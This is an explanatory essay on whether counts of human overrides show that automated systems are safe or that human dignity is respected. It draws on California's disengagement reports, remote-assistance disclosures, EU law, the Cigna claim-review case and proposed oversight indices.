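The filter and the sharing page worked best. Tutors could focus on conversations they found interesting, and they valued the contact with colleagues. Ratings of mastery, which covers how well people understand their task and its results, rose for seven of the eight tutors and stayed the same for the other. These results are only suggestive, because there was no comparison group and the tutors used the new interface for about three weeks at the end of the semester, when their own studies were getting busier.

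Tutors still couldn't tell whether their comments mattered. The researchers had updated the assistant's instructions only once, so later comments had no effect that a screen could show. If people intervene less and less because they think nothing will change, the falling rate in an override log might look like growing trust in the machine and satisfaction with it.

The tutors also disagreed about what the assistant should do. One noticed that he had criticised a behaviour in one conversation and its opposite in another. Such a reviewer could override the machine often without distrusting it or struggling with the interface, because nobody has told him what counts as a good answer. Faas and colleagues conclude that an interface can show reviewers where their judgements differ, but that the teaching team or another responsible body has to set the standard.

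## Can override counts show that a system is safe?

In 2025, Zoox's automated test cars in California drove an average of 60,682 miles per disengagement, Waymo's drove 19,234 and Nuro's 646. Consumer Watchdog's *New CA DMV Numbers Show Uber Robotaxi Partner Nuro Could Not Go* (2026), a press release from an advocacy group, used Nuro's figure to argue that Nuro's technology was too unproven for Uber's planned robotaxi service. The figures alone don't support that conclusion, or the conclusion that Zoox's cars are about three times as safe as Waymo's, because disengagement rates also depend on where each company tests, what it is testing and when its drivers choose to step in.

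### What California required

Until 2026, companies testing automated cars on California's public roads had to report disengagements every year to the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV). A disengagement counted if the technology failed or the test driver had to take control to operate the car safely. Either the car or the driver could initiate it, so not every disengagement was an override. According to *Reliability Analysis of Artificial Intelligence Systems Using Recurrent Events Data* (2021), the reports listed the date, location and cause of each disengagement, and each vehicle's autonomous mileage by month.

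Miles per disengagement is the autonomous mileage divided by the number of disengagements:

| Company, 2025 | Autonomous miles | Disengagements | Miles per disengagement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 3,346,709 | 174 | 19,234 |
| Zoox | 1,213,646 | 20 | 60,682 |
| Nuro | 157,561 | 244 | 646 |

Miles per disengagement can change a lot with a single event when disengagements are rare. One more disengagement would have lowered Zoox's figure by about 2,900 miles, but Waymo's by only 110. If disengagements occur independently, Zoox's 20 are compatible with an underlying figure of roughly 39,000 to 99,000 miles, and Waymo's 174 with one of 17,000 to 22,000. These ranges don't overlap, so chance doesn't explain the ranking. But a difference in disengagement rates doesn't establish a difference in safety.

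### Why the figures don't rank companies

Developers choose their own vehicles, routes and testing strategies, as *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) points out, and California never designed its disengagement reports as a benchmark. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) adds that the reports don't record the type of road. Suppose a car needs a disengagement every 50,000 miles on quiet streets and every 1,000 miles downtown. It averages about 8,500 miles per disengagement if 10% of its test miles are downtown, but only about 2,000 if half are.

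Disengagement reports include mileage, but they don't show how many of those miles were difficult. *Autonomous Vehicle Benchmarking using Unbiased Metrics* (2020) goes too far in claiming that nobody can tell from the reports whether five disengagements happened in 10 miles or in 10,000.

*The purpose of testing* also matters. Waymo's reported mileage for the whole year is less than its driverless cars cover in a week. The company put that weekly distance at more than 4 million miles in February 2026. Those cars have no driver on board to disengage them. If Waymo mainly uses test drivers for new cities and unfinished software, its disengagement figure reflects its hardest driving and is weak evidence about the service that passengers use. Nuro's figure fell from 2,044 miles in 2024 to 646 in 2025, while it was preparing a new robotaxi for San Francisco with Uber and the carmaker Lucid. Its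 software may have become worse, or the company may have started testing something more difficult.

*Driver instructions* can change the count without any change to the car. Two companies with identical software might instruct their drivers differently. One might tell them to take over whenever a child stands near the kerb, while the other tells them to wait until the car makes a mistake. The first company would report more disengagements, although its tests would probably be safer.

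The *definition* of a disengagement was also unclear. California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons*, which explains the state's new regulations, describes the old rule as covering any deactivation of autonomous mode, including routine ones. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020), however, describes California's definition as limited to certain safety-relevant disengagements. Waymo reported 174 disengagements in 2025, about one every two days across its entire test fleet. Drivers must have switched the automation off more often than that just to end their shifts, so the count can't have included every deactivation. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) concludes that the reporting requirement was too imprecise to produce uniform reports or capture every disengagement relevant to safety.

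Finally, companies could leave a lot of driving out of their reports. The reports exclude private roads, other states, simulation and any system below level 3, according to California DMV's *Over 4 Million Test Miles Logged by Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders*. The Robot Report explained in an earlier year that Tesla reported no testing because its "Full Self-Driving" system counted as level 2. A company with no reported disengagements may therefore have had many in driving it left out, or may not have tested at all.

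### What replaced disengagement reports

The DMV published draft regulations for comment in April 2025 and revised them twice. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) announced their approval on 28 April 2026. During the consultation, companies opposed any expansion of disengagement reporting, and the DMV ended up abolishing it. It accepted their argument that drivers often disengage for discretionary or routine reasons, particularly during testing, so a disengagement need not indicate a failure. Companies had 120 days after the regulations took effect to start the new reports:

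| Report | What it covers |
|---|---|
| System failures | Takeovers by a test driver in response to a malfunction or degradation that prevents the system from driving reliably |
| Immobilisations | Driverless cars that become immobilised, with details of any manual intervention |
| Braking events | Automated braking harder than 5 m/s² for at least half a second that slows the car by 3 m/s or more, on roads with a limit of at least 35 mph |
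| Mileage | Autonomous miles on public roads under each testing permit |

The new reports fix some of the old problems. Companies now have to assign each system failure to a set category, such as software, weather or construction. Previously there were none, and *Automated Vehicle Crash Sequences* (2021) notes that researchers had each devised their own. Comparing failure rates on different types of road will still be difficult. Companies have to give the coordinates of each failure to within about 10 metres, but the mileage reports, as the DMV describes them, give totals for each permit, so readers could count the failures on motorways but couldn't calculate the number per motorway mile.

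The narrower definition may also miss overrides that matter. Suppose a car with nothing broken pulls out too close to a cyclist, and the test driver brakes. The software made a bad decision but ran as its engineers wrote it, so a company might not consider this a malfunction. The braking report wouldn't include the case either, because the driver braked, not the car. The DMV can request more information about particular incidents, but only incidents it already knows about.

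### Simulating what the driver prevented

An analyst can keep all the disengagements and estimate which ones prevented a crash, instead of asking companies to leave out the unimportant ones. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* does this for 6.1 million miles driven in the conditions where Waymo intended its cars to operate without a driver. It counts every actual contact between a Waymo car and something else, then adds the disengagements that led to contact when simulated without the driver's intervention.

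Such a *counterfactual simulation* starts from the recorded positions and speeds at the moment of the takeover. The driving software continues in place of the human, and the simulator models how other road users would have responded. Because their responses are uncertain, the analyst can run each case many times and use the share of runs that end in contact:

> contacts expected without a driver = actual contacts + the sum of the chances of contact after each takeover

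For example, suppose test drivers take over 200 times in a million miles and the cars have 4 actual contacts. Each takeover is then simulated many times as if the driver had not taken over. Ten of the takeovers lead to contact in 60% of their simulations, and the other 190 never do. The estimate is 4 + 10 × 0.6 = 10 contacts per million miles. The software would look far less safe than this if judged by the 200 takeovers alone, and safer than this if judged by the 4 contacts alone.

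This method largely solves the problem of driver instructions. A nervous driver's extra takeovers add nothing to the total if the car would have avoided contact without them. If a driver fails to take over when she should, the resulting contact is counted as a real one instead of a simulated one. Ideally, the estimate would be the same however cautious the driver was, and an analyst would only have to remove contacts that a takeover caused.

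But the estimate is sensitive to how the simulator models other road users. Suppose in the example they brake half a second later than the analyst assumed. The chance of contact might rise to 90% for the ten risky takeovers and from zero to 30% for another ten. The estimate would then be 16 contacts per million miles, which is 60% higher with the same software and drivers.

The simulated software must also make the mistakes it would have made on the road. If the car's sensors missed a cyclist but the simulator gives the software the cyclist's exact position, the takeover will look unnecessary. If only collisions are counted, a car that would have missed a pedestrian by ten centimetres adds nothing to the total. Counting near misses requires a threshold for how close a near miss is.

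A company that simulates its own product also has an interest in the result. One way to check the simulator is to run it on stretches of driving without a takeover and compare its predictions with what other road users did. Outsiders could repeat that check only if the company gave them the recordings.

### Disengagements compared with crashes

Crash data measure harm directly and don't require a simulator. Waymo told the US Senate in February 2026 that over its first 127 million driverless miles, its cars had 90% fewer crashes with serious injuries or worse than human drivers in the same areas. By September, the claim was 95%, according to Carscoops' *Waymo Says Its Cars Are Involved In 95% Fewer Serious Crashes* (2026). These are the company's own comparisons, and they depend on a fair estimate of how often humans would have crashed on the same roads. But they cover the cars that carry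 passengers, with no test driver to prevent crashes.

California's reports don't show what share of disengagements prevented an accident, so converting disengagements into crashes requires an assumption. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) treats one disengagement per 60,000 miles as equivalent to one potential accident per 750,000 to 3 million miles, which implies that 2% to 8% of disengagements prevented an accident. The actual share would differ between companies whose drivers take over early and those whose drivers wait longer. Applying the same percentages to Waymo's 2025 figure gives one potential accident per 240,000 to 960,000 miles, which triples the apparent danger only because the starting disengagement rate is different.

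Crash data are weak evidence because crashes are rare. *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with 'zero notable incidents'* (Compton, 2026) reports Tesla's claim about its robotaxis without human supervision on board. Even if "notable incidents" included every crash, the rule of three would put the upper limit on the crash rate at about 7.9 per million miles. *Safety Case Templates* cites an estimate of 4.7 per million miles for cars across the United States in 2018, so Tesla's record is compatible with a crash rate well above average.

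Estimating a death rate requires far more driving. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* calculates an upper limit of 0.42 deaths per 100 million miles from 7.14 million miles without a death. The correct limit is 42 per 100 million, a hundred times higher. US roads have roughly 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, so a company would need about 250 million miles without a death to show that its cars have a lower rate.

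Regulators can't wait for that much driving before allowing any. Understanding Robots' *Tesla is finally scaling up driverless robotaxi service* argues that the best evidence of safety comes from large driverless services, but people want evidence before such services begin. It reports that Waymo had driven more than 270 million driverless miles by July 2026, a record no newcomer can offer. Disengagement data are available much earlier, but they come from cars with a safety driver on board, and a car's performance with a safety driver doesn't necessarily predict its performance without one.

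### What companies disclose about remote assistance

When a driverless car cannot determine how to proceed, it can send a request for help to staff at a remote centre. In February 2026, Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies how often this happens. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, published by Markey's office, reports that all seven declined to give a figure. Interiano (2026), responding for the driverless truck company Aurora in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, wrote only that the frequency varies.

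In letters published in the same file, Waymo called the information a trade secret, and May Mobility added that companies' figures aren't comparable because nobody has standardised them. May Mobility's objection is reasonable, because a single figure for "interventions per mile" would combine different kinds of events. Most remote assistance isn't an override, since the staff member gives advice that the software can reject. Waymo's cars resolve the vast majority of their requests before anyone answers. Tesla's remote staff, however, can take over as a last resort and drive the car at up to 10 mph. Companies could still publish separate counts of requests, answers, rejected advice and direct control, so the lack of a standard is no reason to withhold all four.

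The numbers that companies did provide are of little use for estimating how often remote staff handled requests. Waymo had about 70 remote staff on duty at any time for more than 3,000 cars. In a week, those staff worked about 11,760 hours while the cars drove 4 million miles. If each request took 30 seconds, the staff could handle at most one every 2.8 miles, and the true rate could be anywhere below that. Waymo also wrote that requests per mile had fallen materially, but it gave no rates, so outsiders can't check the size of the fall.

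Motional disclosed that unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90% of remote interactions in 2022 and now account for about 6%. It credits the drop to better lane changes and avoidance manoeuvres. That's plausible, but the share alone doesn't show whether obstacle requests became rarer. If a fleet had 90 obstacle requests and 10 others a day in 2022, and now has 90 obstacle requests and 1,410 others, the obstacle share would also have fallen from 90% to 6%.

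A low average can also hide moments when many cars need help at once. Thubron's *Tesla says its US-based robotaxi support is better than Waymo's Philippines team* describes a December 2025 blackout in San Francisco that caused a spike in requests from Waymo's cars and overwhelmed the remote staff. Clusters of cars sat motionless at intersections. A company could have few requests per mile over the year and still be unprepared for such a day, so it would make sense to report the request rate for the busiest hours as well as the average.

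Human help can also cause harm, so not every intervention should count as a success. Markey's office cites a National Transportation Safety Board investigation that found a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign extended after relying on incorrect information from a remote assistant.

### When does a falling count mean rising safety?

Suppose drivers override a car 40 times in 100,000 miles one year and 20 times the next. The overrides in either year fall into two groups:

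> overrides = dangerous situations × share in which the driver acts + precautionary overrides

The total can halve for different reasons, as these invented figures per 100,000 miles show:

| | Dangerous situations | Driver acts in | Precautionary overrides | Total overrides | Dangerous situations missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last year | 20 | 18 | 22 | 40 | 2 |
| This year, better software | 10 | 9 | 11 | 20 | 1 |
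| This year, inattentive drivers | 20 | 9 | 11 | 20 | 11 |
| This year, new instructions | 20 | 18 | 2 | 20 | 2 |

The cars are safer if the software improved, but the tests have become much more dangerous if drivers stopped paying attention. Sorting the overrides into necessary and precautionary ones would reveal the change in instructions, but it wouldn't distinguish better software from inattentive drivers, because both cases have 9 necessary overrides and 11 precautionary ones. They differ in the dangerous situations where nobody acted, which an override log doesn't record.

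To present the fall in overrides as progress, a company therefore has to rule out other explanations. It has to show *comparable exposure*, meaning that the cars drove on similar roads, at similar times and in similar weather, or that an analyst has adjusted for the differences. It also has to show *a stable threshold*, meaning that drivers would still step in in the same situations. The company can test the threshold by showing experienced drivers undated recordings from both years and asking whether they would have taken over.

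*Continued vigilance* is harder to establish, partly because good software makes the job uneventful. At Zoox's 2025 rate, a test driver who covers 100 miles per shift would see a disengagement about once in 600 shifts, which gives her little practice or reason to expect trouble. In Anthropic's seeded test, people rejected the dangerous command less often later in a session. Test drivers are professionals with a different task, so the size of the decline may not carry over, but there's no good reason to assume that they stay equally vigilant throughout a shift.

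*Automated Vehicle Crash Sequences* describes a 2016 study in which Dixit and colleagues found that months with more automatic disengagements also had more manual ones. They interpreted this as a sign of how much test drivers trusted the cars, but a simpler explanation is that both numbers rise when companies drive more miles. The reports for 2015 to 2017 also included reaction times, but these were measured only from when the car alerted the driver to a failure, so they don't show whether drivers noticed mistakes when the car gave no alert.

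A company could test directly whether drivers catch errors by seeding some on purpose. On a closed track or in a simulator, it could make the car drift towards a barrier without warning and record how many drivers catch it in time. Repeating the test with the same drivers after months in which they rarely had to intervene would show whether their attention had declined.

Inattention can't easily explain every fall in disengagement rates, though. According to *Reliability Analysis of Artificial Intelligence Systems*, Zoox had about 0.6 disengagements per 1,000 miles between December 2017 and November 2019. In 2025 the rate was 0.016, which is 97% lower. For inattention alone to cause that drop, drivers would have to ignore nearly everything they used to react to, and crashes should have risen sharply. A change in routes or definitions is a more serious alternative to better software as an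 explanation, since it could lower the rate without affecting crash reports.

The last condition is *a demonstrated link to harm*. A company can't show this link by comparing disengagements with crashes in the same tests, because a driver who takes over in time turns a potential crash into a disengagement. The most attentive drivers might have the most disengagements and the fewest crashes. A better test is whether software versions with fewer disengagements also produce fewer simulated contacts, or fewer crashes per mile when the cars run without a driver.

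### What the counts are good for

The best argument for keeping override counts is that they accumulate quickly. At the 2018 crash rate for cars in the United States, Nuro could have expected fewer than one crash in the 157,561 miles it tested in 2025, but it had 244 disengagements. If an update halved the disengagement rate, Nuro would record about 41 disengagements in the two months before the update and 20 in the two months after, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. Nuro would need about 55 years of testing at its 2025 pace to collect 41 crashes for a similar comparison.

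Each disengagement also has a location and a cause. If a third of takeovers occur at unprotected left turns, engineers know what to work on before anyone gets hurt. After changing the software, they can replay the recorded takeovers to see whether the new version handles them, then send the cars back to the same junctions with the same drivers and instructions.

That is possible because a single programme controls its own routes, instructions and definitions, while a regulator comparing Zoox with Waymo controls none of them. So the DMV was right that disengagements are a poor public measure of safety, but this is no reason for companies to stop counting them. When a company applies to remove the driver, the DMV could still ask for its internal disengagement trend, together with the test routes, the instructions to drivers and any vigilance test results.

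## Can override figures show that human dignity is respected?

Between 2014 and 2019, Polish job centres used an algorithm that sorted unemployed people into three categories, which determined how much support they got. Advisers were allowed to change a person's category. But the European Data Protection Supervisor's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) reports that advisers had too many cases, too little training and no clear guidance on when to override. Some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides because they feared scrutiny from their superiors.

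The dignity of both the adviser and the job seeker is at stake in such an office. The adviser may be a supervisor in name only, and the job seeker may get a machine's decision with an adviser's signature on it. An override ratio measures only what the adviser did, so it is incomplete evidence about her position and even weaker evidence about how the office treated the job seeker.

### What each person is owed

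In Kant's *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), every rational being has a worth beyond any price, and nobody may use such a being merely as a means. No employer or official can take that worth away, so no statistic can measure it. A statistic could at most help show whether an organisation respected that worth, and accounts of dignity differ on what respect requires.

Scholars emphasise different aspects of dignity. The sociologist Randy Hodson, in *Dignity at Work* (2001), counts limits on workers' autonomy among the main threats to their dignity. The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron argues that a legal hearing respects people's dignity because it treats them as having their own point of view to present. The philosopher Rainer Forst holds that respecting people's dignity means recognising their right to justification for what others do to them.

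| | The operator | The person decided about |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | can change the machine's output without being punished for it | can contest the decision |
| Being heard | can raise objections with someone able to change the system | can present her side to someone who considers it |
| Reasons | knows why the machine recommended this | learns why she got this decision, in terms she can challenge |

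An override ratio gives some evidence of the operator's authority and almost none about the other five cells. The two people's interests can also conflict. In Clark County, staff used their authority over the risk tool to detain 73 young people whose scores didn't warrant detention. Those overrides are good evidence that staff could depart from the tool, but they don't show that anyone listened to the young people.

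Giving operators more authority doesn't necessarily protect the people they make decisions about. EDPS describes a study by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre of 1,400 professionals in hiring and lending, some of whom got recommendations from an AI system, either a version designed to reduce bias or one that wasn't. The professionals were no more likely to follow the fair recommendations than the unfair ones, and they tended to put their company's interests ahead of fairness.

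### What European law requires

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on explicit consent. An organisation that relies on the contract or consent exception must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision.

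Article 22 of the GDPR covers decisions based "solely" on automated processing. Under guidelines that the EU's data protection authorities finalised in 2018, a human signature alone doesn't take a decision outside the article. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data. Someone who routinely applies the machine's output without any real influence on the result doesn't meet this standard. An override ratio doesn't establish any of these conditions, although frequent overrides suggest that the reviewer has some influence.

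The override ratio may matter more after a 2023 judgment about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. The EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on the score to decide whether to grant a loan. A lender that hardly ever departs from the score probably draws strongly on it. But the court set no percentage, and a lender could agree with most scores after examining each application carefully.

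If a company shows that its staff actually make the decisions, Article 22 of the GDPR no longer applies, and neither do the rights to human intervention and contestation that come with it. A company could therefore use a respectable override ratio to argue that applicants have fewer rights. Applicants would still keep their other GDPR rights, such as access to their data.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act (2024) requires providers to design high-risk systems so that overseers can understand the system's limits, remain aware of automation bias and interpret the output correctly. Overseers must also be able to disregard, override or reverse the output, and to stop the system. Article 26 requires organisations that use such a system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. These requirements concern what overseers are able to do, so the number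 of overrides doesn't show on its own whether an organisation has met them.

The high-risk duties in Articles 14 and 26 don't apply yet. They were due to take effect on 2 August 2026 for uses such as hiring, credit scoring and welfare, and a year later for AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices. The National Law Review reported in July 2026, in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, that an amending law had moved the dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. Article 22 of the GDPR is the more immediate constraint on decisions about individuals.

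### What regulators treat as evidence

EDPS identifies twelve false assumptions about human oversight and says that its paper doesn't offer a legal interpretation. Several of the assumptions concern whether a formal power to override is usable in practice. Organisations assume that operators have the authority to decide, that the interface lets them intervene in time, that they know when to do so, and that they intend to protect the people affected. If any of these assumptions is wrong, an override button may not give anyone much control.

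Experts outside an organisation can lack authority, just as its staff can. In 2020, an algorithm used by Ofqual, England's exam regulator, gave about 40% of students lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual's external advisory group had no power to change how the algorithm was applied. EDPS adds that even when the rules give operators authority, fear of the consequences can stop them from using it.

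A decision can be automated even if a human supervises it. EDPS proposes that organisations treat a system as if it were deciding by itself when operators rely heavily on its recommendations. A very low override ratio would be an obvious reason to apply this presumption, but EDPS doesn't say how low it would have to be.

The paper does use a figure of this kind when it discusses audits. An external audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, found that police officers followed its recommendations in 95% of cases. EDPS comments that such agreement may reflect trust in the tool but also raises questions about whether officers are exercising their own judgement. This is a reasonable use of the number. It gives auditors a reason to ask what officers read, how long they took and what happened to colleagues who disagreed, though auditors need other evidence to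 answer those questions.

Guidance on AI from the UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) goes further, treating the number of times reviewers accept or reject an output, and their reasons, as a key part of monitoring. The ICO may regard decisions as solely automated if reviewers routinely agree with the system and can't demonstrate that they genuinely assessed its outputs. Routine agreement alone therefore doesn't count against an organisation, and the guidance sets no minimum override rate.

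Review time has a similar status. The EDPS wants organisations to give reviewers enough time, and says the right amount depends on the task. Checking that a photograph shows someone driving takes less time than judging whether the driver is breaking the law. A universal minimum would make little sense, but a review time can still be too short for any plausible version of a particular task.

### 1.2 seconds per claim

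In March 2023, the investigative newsroom ProPublica reported on how the US health insurer Cigna refused certain claims. Software flagged claims for tests or procedures that Cigna didn't cover for the patient's diagnosis, and the company's doctors signed the refusals. Over two months in 2022, doctors refused more than 300,000 claims this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total.

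Nobody can read a medical file in 1.2 seconds, so the figure is strong evidence that doctors didn't consider most patients' circumstances individually. Long review times would be weaker evidence that they had, because a doctor may leave a file open while she answers the phone, or spend ten minutes on it without feeling free to disagree with the software.

An average also hides how the time was distributed. A former Cigna doctor told ProPublica that it took about ten seconds to submit 50 refusals at once, or 0.2 seconds each. Suppose doctors handled 99% of the claims at that speed and spent 100 seconds on each of the others. The average would still be 1.2 seconds, but doctors would have looked at only about 3,000 of the 300,000 claims. To show that its doctors really review claims, an insurer would have to publish the share of decisions that took less time than anyone needs to read the file.

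Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete, and denied that its doctors rejected claims without examining them. It said the system speeds up payment for common, low-cost tests and treatments by checking that the codes on a claim are correct. It also said the check happens after treatment, so it doesn't deny anyone care.

The reply has some force. If the task is only to compare two codes, one second may be enough, and a machine could do it without a doctor. But then the doctor's signature isn't evidence that a doctor considered the patient. A patient who gets an unexpected bill is owed an accurate account of who or what refused her claim, and why, even if she has already had the treatment.

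In July 2023, patients sued Cigna in federal court in California (*Kisting-Leung v. Cigna*). Part of the dispute is whether the software's role was compatible with insurance plans that left decisions about medical necessity to a medical director. In March 2025, the judge allowed some claims to proceed and dismissed others. At that stage, a judge asks only whether the allegations would support a claim if true, so the ruling didn't establish how Cigna's doctors had worked.

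### Scores for authority and agency

The EDPS calls for standard measures of how well human oversight works. *A Comprehensive Survey and Classification of Evaluation Criteria for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (McCormack and Bendechache, 2024) reviewed 63 publications and found many formulas for fairness but only limited research on quantifiable measures of human agency and oversight. Most of the existing measures were questions, such as whether staff had been trained and whether someone could stop the system. Several researchers have since proposed measures that include overrides.

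*Trust by Design* (Merchán-Cruz, Gabelaia and colleagues, 2025) presents an ethical framework for factories where people work alongside robots and AI. It links human-centred industry to workers' dignity and lists override statistics among measures of ethical performance, along with trust surveys, incidents and complaints. According to the paper, an extremely high override rate may be a sign of distrust or of a useless system, while zero overrides despite errors may be a sign of complacency.

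Those readings concern trust more than dignity. A worker might rely on a robot exactly as much as she should and still have no say in how she does her job. Merchán-Cruz and colleagues also give no range for a healthy rate, and they illustrate the framework with scenarios instead of testing it on workplace data. They suggest that a company could reassure people by reporting that a human had reviewed 100% of the AI's decisions that month. This would be risky, because an insurer whose doctors signed all its refusals in batches could report the same figure.

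Chirgwin (2026), in *Human Authority in the Age of Intelligent Systems*, proposes a Human Authority Index for industries such as mining, where a few operators may supervise a whole fleet of driverless trucks. The index awards up to 100 points:

| Dimension | Points available |
|---|---|
| Decision clarity | override capability 8, ownership of decisions 7, escalation 6, explainability 4 |
| Cognitive sustainability | practised skill 10, mental workload 8, a role that requires judgement 7 |
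| Psychosocial safety | agency and influence 7, safety to speak up 7, meaningful work 6, fair monitoring 5 |
| Work design | allocation of tasks and authority 10, competence and training 9, interface 6 |

The 8 points for override capability depend on whether a human can meaningfully override the output and whether the organisation has documented and tested how to do so. The number of overrides doesn't affect the score. This scoring fits the idea of authority better than an override ratio does, because an operator who can stop a truck has that authority even on days when no truck needs stopping. The other 92 points cover much of what the override ratio leaves out, such as whether operators would be blamed for intervening.

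Because the points are added together, a mine where nobody could override the trucks could in principle score 92 out of 100, higher than a mine with good override controls and mediocre training. Users can also adjust the weights to suit their circumstances, so two companies' totals may not be comparable.

The index also focuses on the person responsible for the system more than the person affected by its decisions, though the dignity of both is at stake. Its explainability item covers whether the accountable executive understands the system well enough to exercise judgement. None of the fourteen items covers whether someone affected by a decision can understand or contest it. This omission may matter little for haul trucks, but it would be a serious gap if a welfare office or an insurer adopted the index.

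Chirgwin describes the index as a conceptual model and leaves its validation to future research, although an appendix refers to the scoring instrument as already deployed. The paper reports no scores from real workplaces. The 34% rise in near-miss reports after a mine redesigned its control room comes from an illustrative scenario, so it isn't evidence that the index works. Until someone shows that operators in higher-scoring workplaces are more likely to intervene when they should, the index is more useful as a checklist than as a measurement.

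In *Combodied Agents*, Ding, Wang and colleagues (2026) consider AI agents that support one person over a long period, for instance by helping her manage her health. The operator is then also the person affected. In their example, an older adult misses a dose of medication. Repeated reminders from the agent would be helpful if she forgot the dose but disrespectful if she deliberately refused it.

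Their measures of *agency preservation* include whether the agent accepts a refusal, how often the user's corrections succeed, how long they take, whether the agent's actions can be undone, and whether the user can still manage without the agent. They also include whether a correction carries over to later behaviour. If a user tells the agent to stop reminding her about a drug, it might stop within a second but remind her again the next morning. Her time to override would look excellent even though the agent had ignored her decision.

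Ding and colleagues reject a single overall score, and in high-stakes uses they don't let a good average make up for a severe failure of autonomy or consent. The same rule would fix the Human Authority Index, since a mine without a working override would fail however many points it earned elsewhere. So far, Ding and colleagues have only proposed their measures and have not reported test results. Some measures will also be hard to interpret, because an agent that accepts every refusal may respect a competent patient's choice but abandon a patient who is confused.

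### Authority that nobody uses

The main objection to using an override ratio as evidence of authority is that people can have authority without using it, so even a ratio of zero is compatible with a lot of authority. A US president who vetoes nothing all year may still have shaped many laws, because Congress drops bills it expects him to veto. Similarly, developers who know that experienced officials will reject careless recommendations may fix the software before the officials have to override it.

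Officials can have a high override ratio and still have very little discretion. When US probation officers make policy overrides, for example, they are applying their agency's rules rather than their own judgement. An official may also override often but have a manager who reverses most of her changes.

What matters for authority is whether an official can act when she disagrees. Suppose two offices each handle 1,000 recommendations, and officials record their own view of every case before they see the machine's:

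| | Office A | Office B |
|---|---|---|
| Official's first view differs from the machine's | 20 | 200 |
| Official overrides the machine | 20 | 20 |
| Override ratio | 2% | 2% |
| Disagreements that end in an override | 100% | 10% |

The officials in Office A act on every disagreement, and those in Office B act on only one in ten. Unlike the catch rate, this comparison doesn't require knowing who was right, which helps when the question is about authority. The EDPS mentions recording first views in this way, as Schemmer and colleagues did in their experiment.

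The 10% figure doesn't prove that the officials in Office B lack authority. Some may have sincerely changed their minds after seeing the machine's recommendation. Others may have given in because their manager dislikes overrides. Confidential interviews about a sample of the 180 abandoned disagreements could help separate these two groups, as could checking what happened to the officials who did override.

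Defenders of the override ratio can reply that a power nobody uses may come to exist only formally. The British monarch can formally refuse assent to a bill, but no monarch has done so since 1708, and hardly anyone expects it to happen again. In an office where nobody has overridden the software for years, a new official can't tell from her colleagues' behaviour whether she is allowed to override it.

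People may also keep formal authority over a decision while their capacity to exercise it declines through disuse, as Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Silent Cost of Artificial Intelligence Assistance*. They distinguish momentary attention, which a person can restore by taking a break from the machine's output, from underlying skill, which takes sustained practice to rebuild. An interface that makes an official pause and think would restore her attention, but if her skill has gone, she would feel in control without being able to judge the case.

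Margondai and colleagues' most direct evidence is a study at several medical centres of doctors who perform colonoscopies. After several months of routinely working with AI assistance, the doctors detected fewer precancerous growths when they worked without it. People who rely heavily on satellite navigation also had poorer spatial memory when they had to find their own way. Some of the studies are correlational or haven't been peer reviewed, and Margondai and colleagues call the evidence "convergent rather than conclusive". The evidence also concerns skills, so it only indirectly supports their broader theory about the surrender of autonomy.

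The reply is right that disuse can weaken authority, but that doesn't justify relying on the override ratio. An official who reads every file and forms her own view is practising her judgement even if she always agrees with the machine, while a colleague who rejects every tenth recommendation to look independent has a higher ratio without practising his. A long period without overrides is a good reason to test whether staff can still decide cases unaided and whether an override would stand. If they can and it would, the lack of overrides is no longer much cause for concern.

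### Appeals and the people who don't make them

Appeals provide more direct evidence than overrides about the person affected by a decision, because an appeal starts with that person's objection, while an override depends on what the operator notices. A reversal shows that the person could get the decision changed. But the reversal rate covers only people who appealed, usually a small minority.

KFF, a US health-policy research organisation, analysed requests for advance approval of care in Medicare Advantage, the privately run version of the public insurance programme for older people. In 2023, insurers refused 3.2 million requests in full or in part. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.7% of the refusals, and 81.7% of those appeals succeeded at least partly. The figures cover all refusals, whether or not software was involved.

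Multiplying the two percentages shows that appeals overturned about 9.6% of all refusals. If every patient had appealed, the share overturned could have been anywhere from 9.6% to about 98%, because nobody knows how the other appeals would have ended. People probably appeal more often when they have a strong case, so the 82% success rate is likely too high for refusals in general. A successful appeal also doesn't prove that the insurer's first decision was a mistake, because the doctor may have sent documents that were missing from the original request.

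Appealing takes time, confidence and often help from someone who knows the system. People also need to know there is something to contest, and EDPS points out that they may be unaware that an automated system made a decision about them. Small sums discourage appeals too. ProPublica reported that Cigna expected only about 5% of patients to appeal the refusals its software had flagged.

These obstacles can make a system look fairest where it does the most unnoticed harm. Suppose a benefits tool wrongly refuses 200 people in each of two districts. In the first district, an advice centre helps 40% of them appeal. In the second, which has no such centre, 5% appeal. If every appeal succeeds, the city sees 80 reversals in the first district and 10 in the second. It might conclude that the tool works much better in the second district. If it uses the reversals to correct the tool, most of its evidence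 will come from the first.

A fall in complaints has the same weakness. Merchán-Cruz and colleagues would count it as a success if privacy complaints dropped to zero after a company explained how it used workers' data. The explanation may have satisfied the workers, or they may have concluded that complaining was pointless. An organisation can find out more by fully reviewing a random sample of refusals that nobody appealed. The EDPS warns that reviewing samples comes too late to prevent harm and leaves everyone outside the sample without a remedy, so it can't replace the right to appeal.

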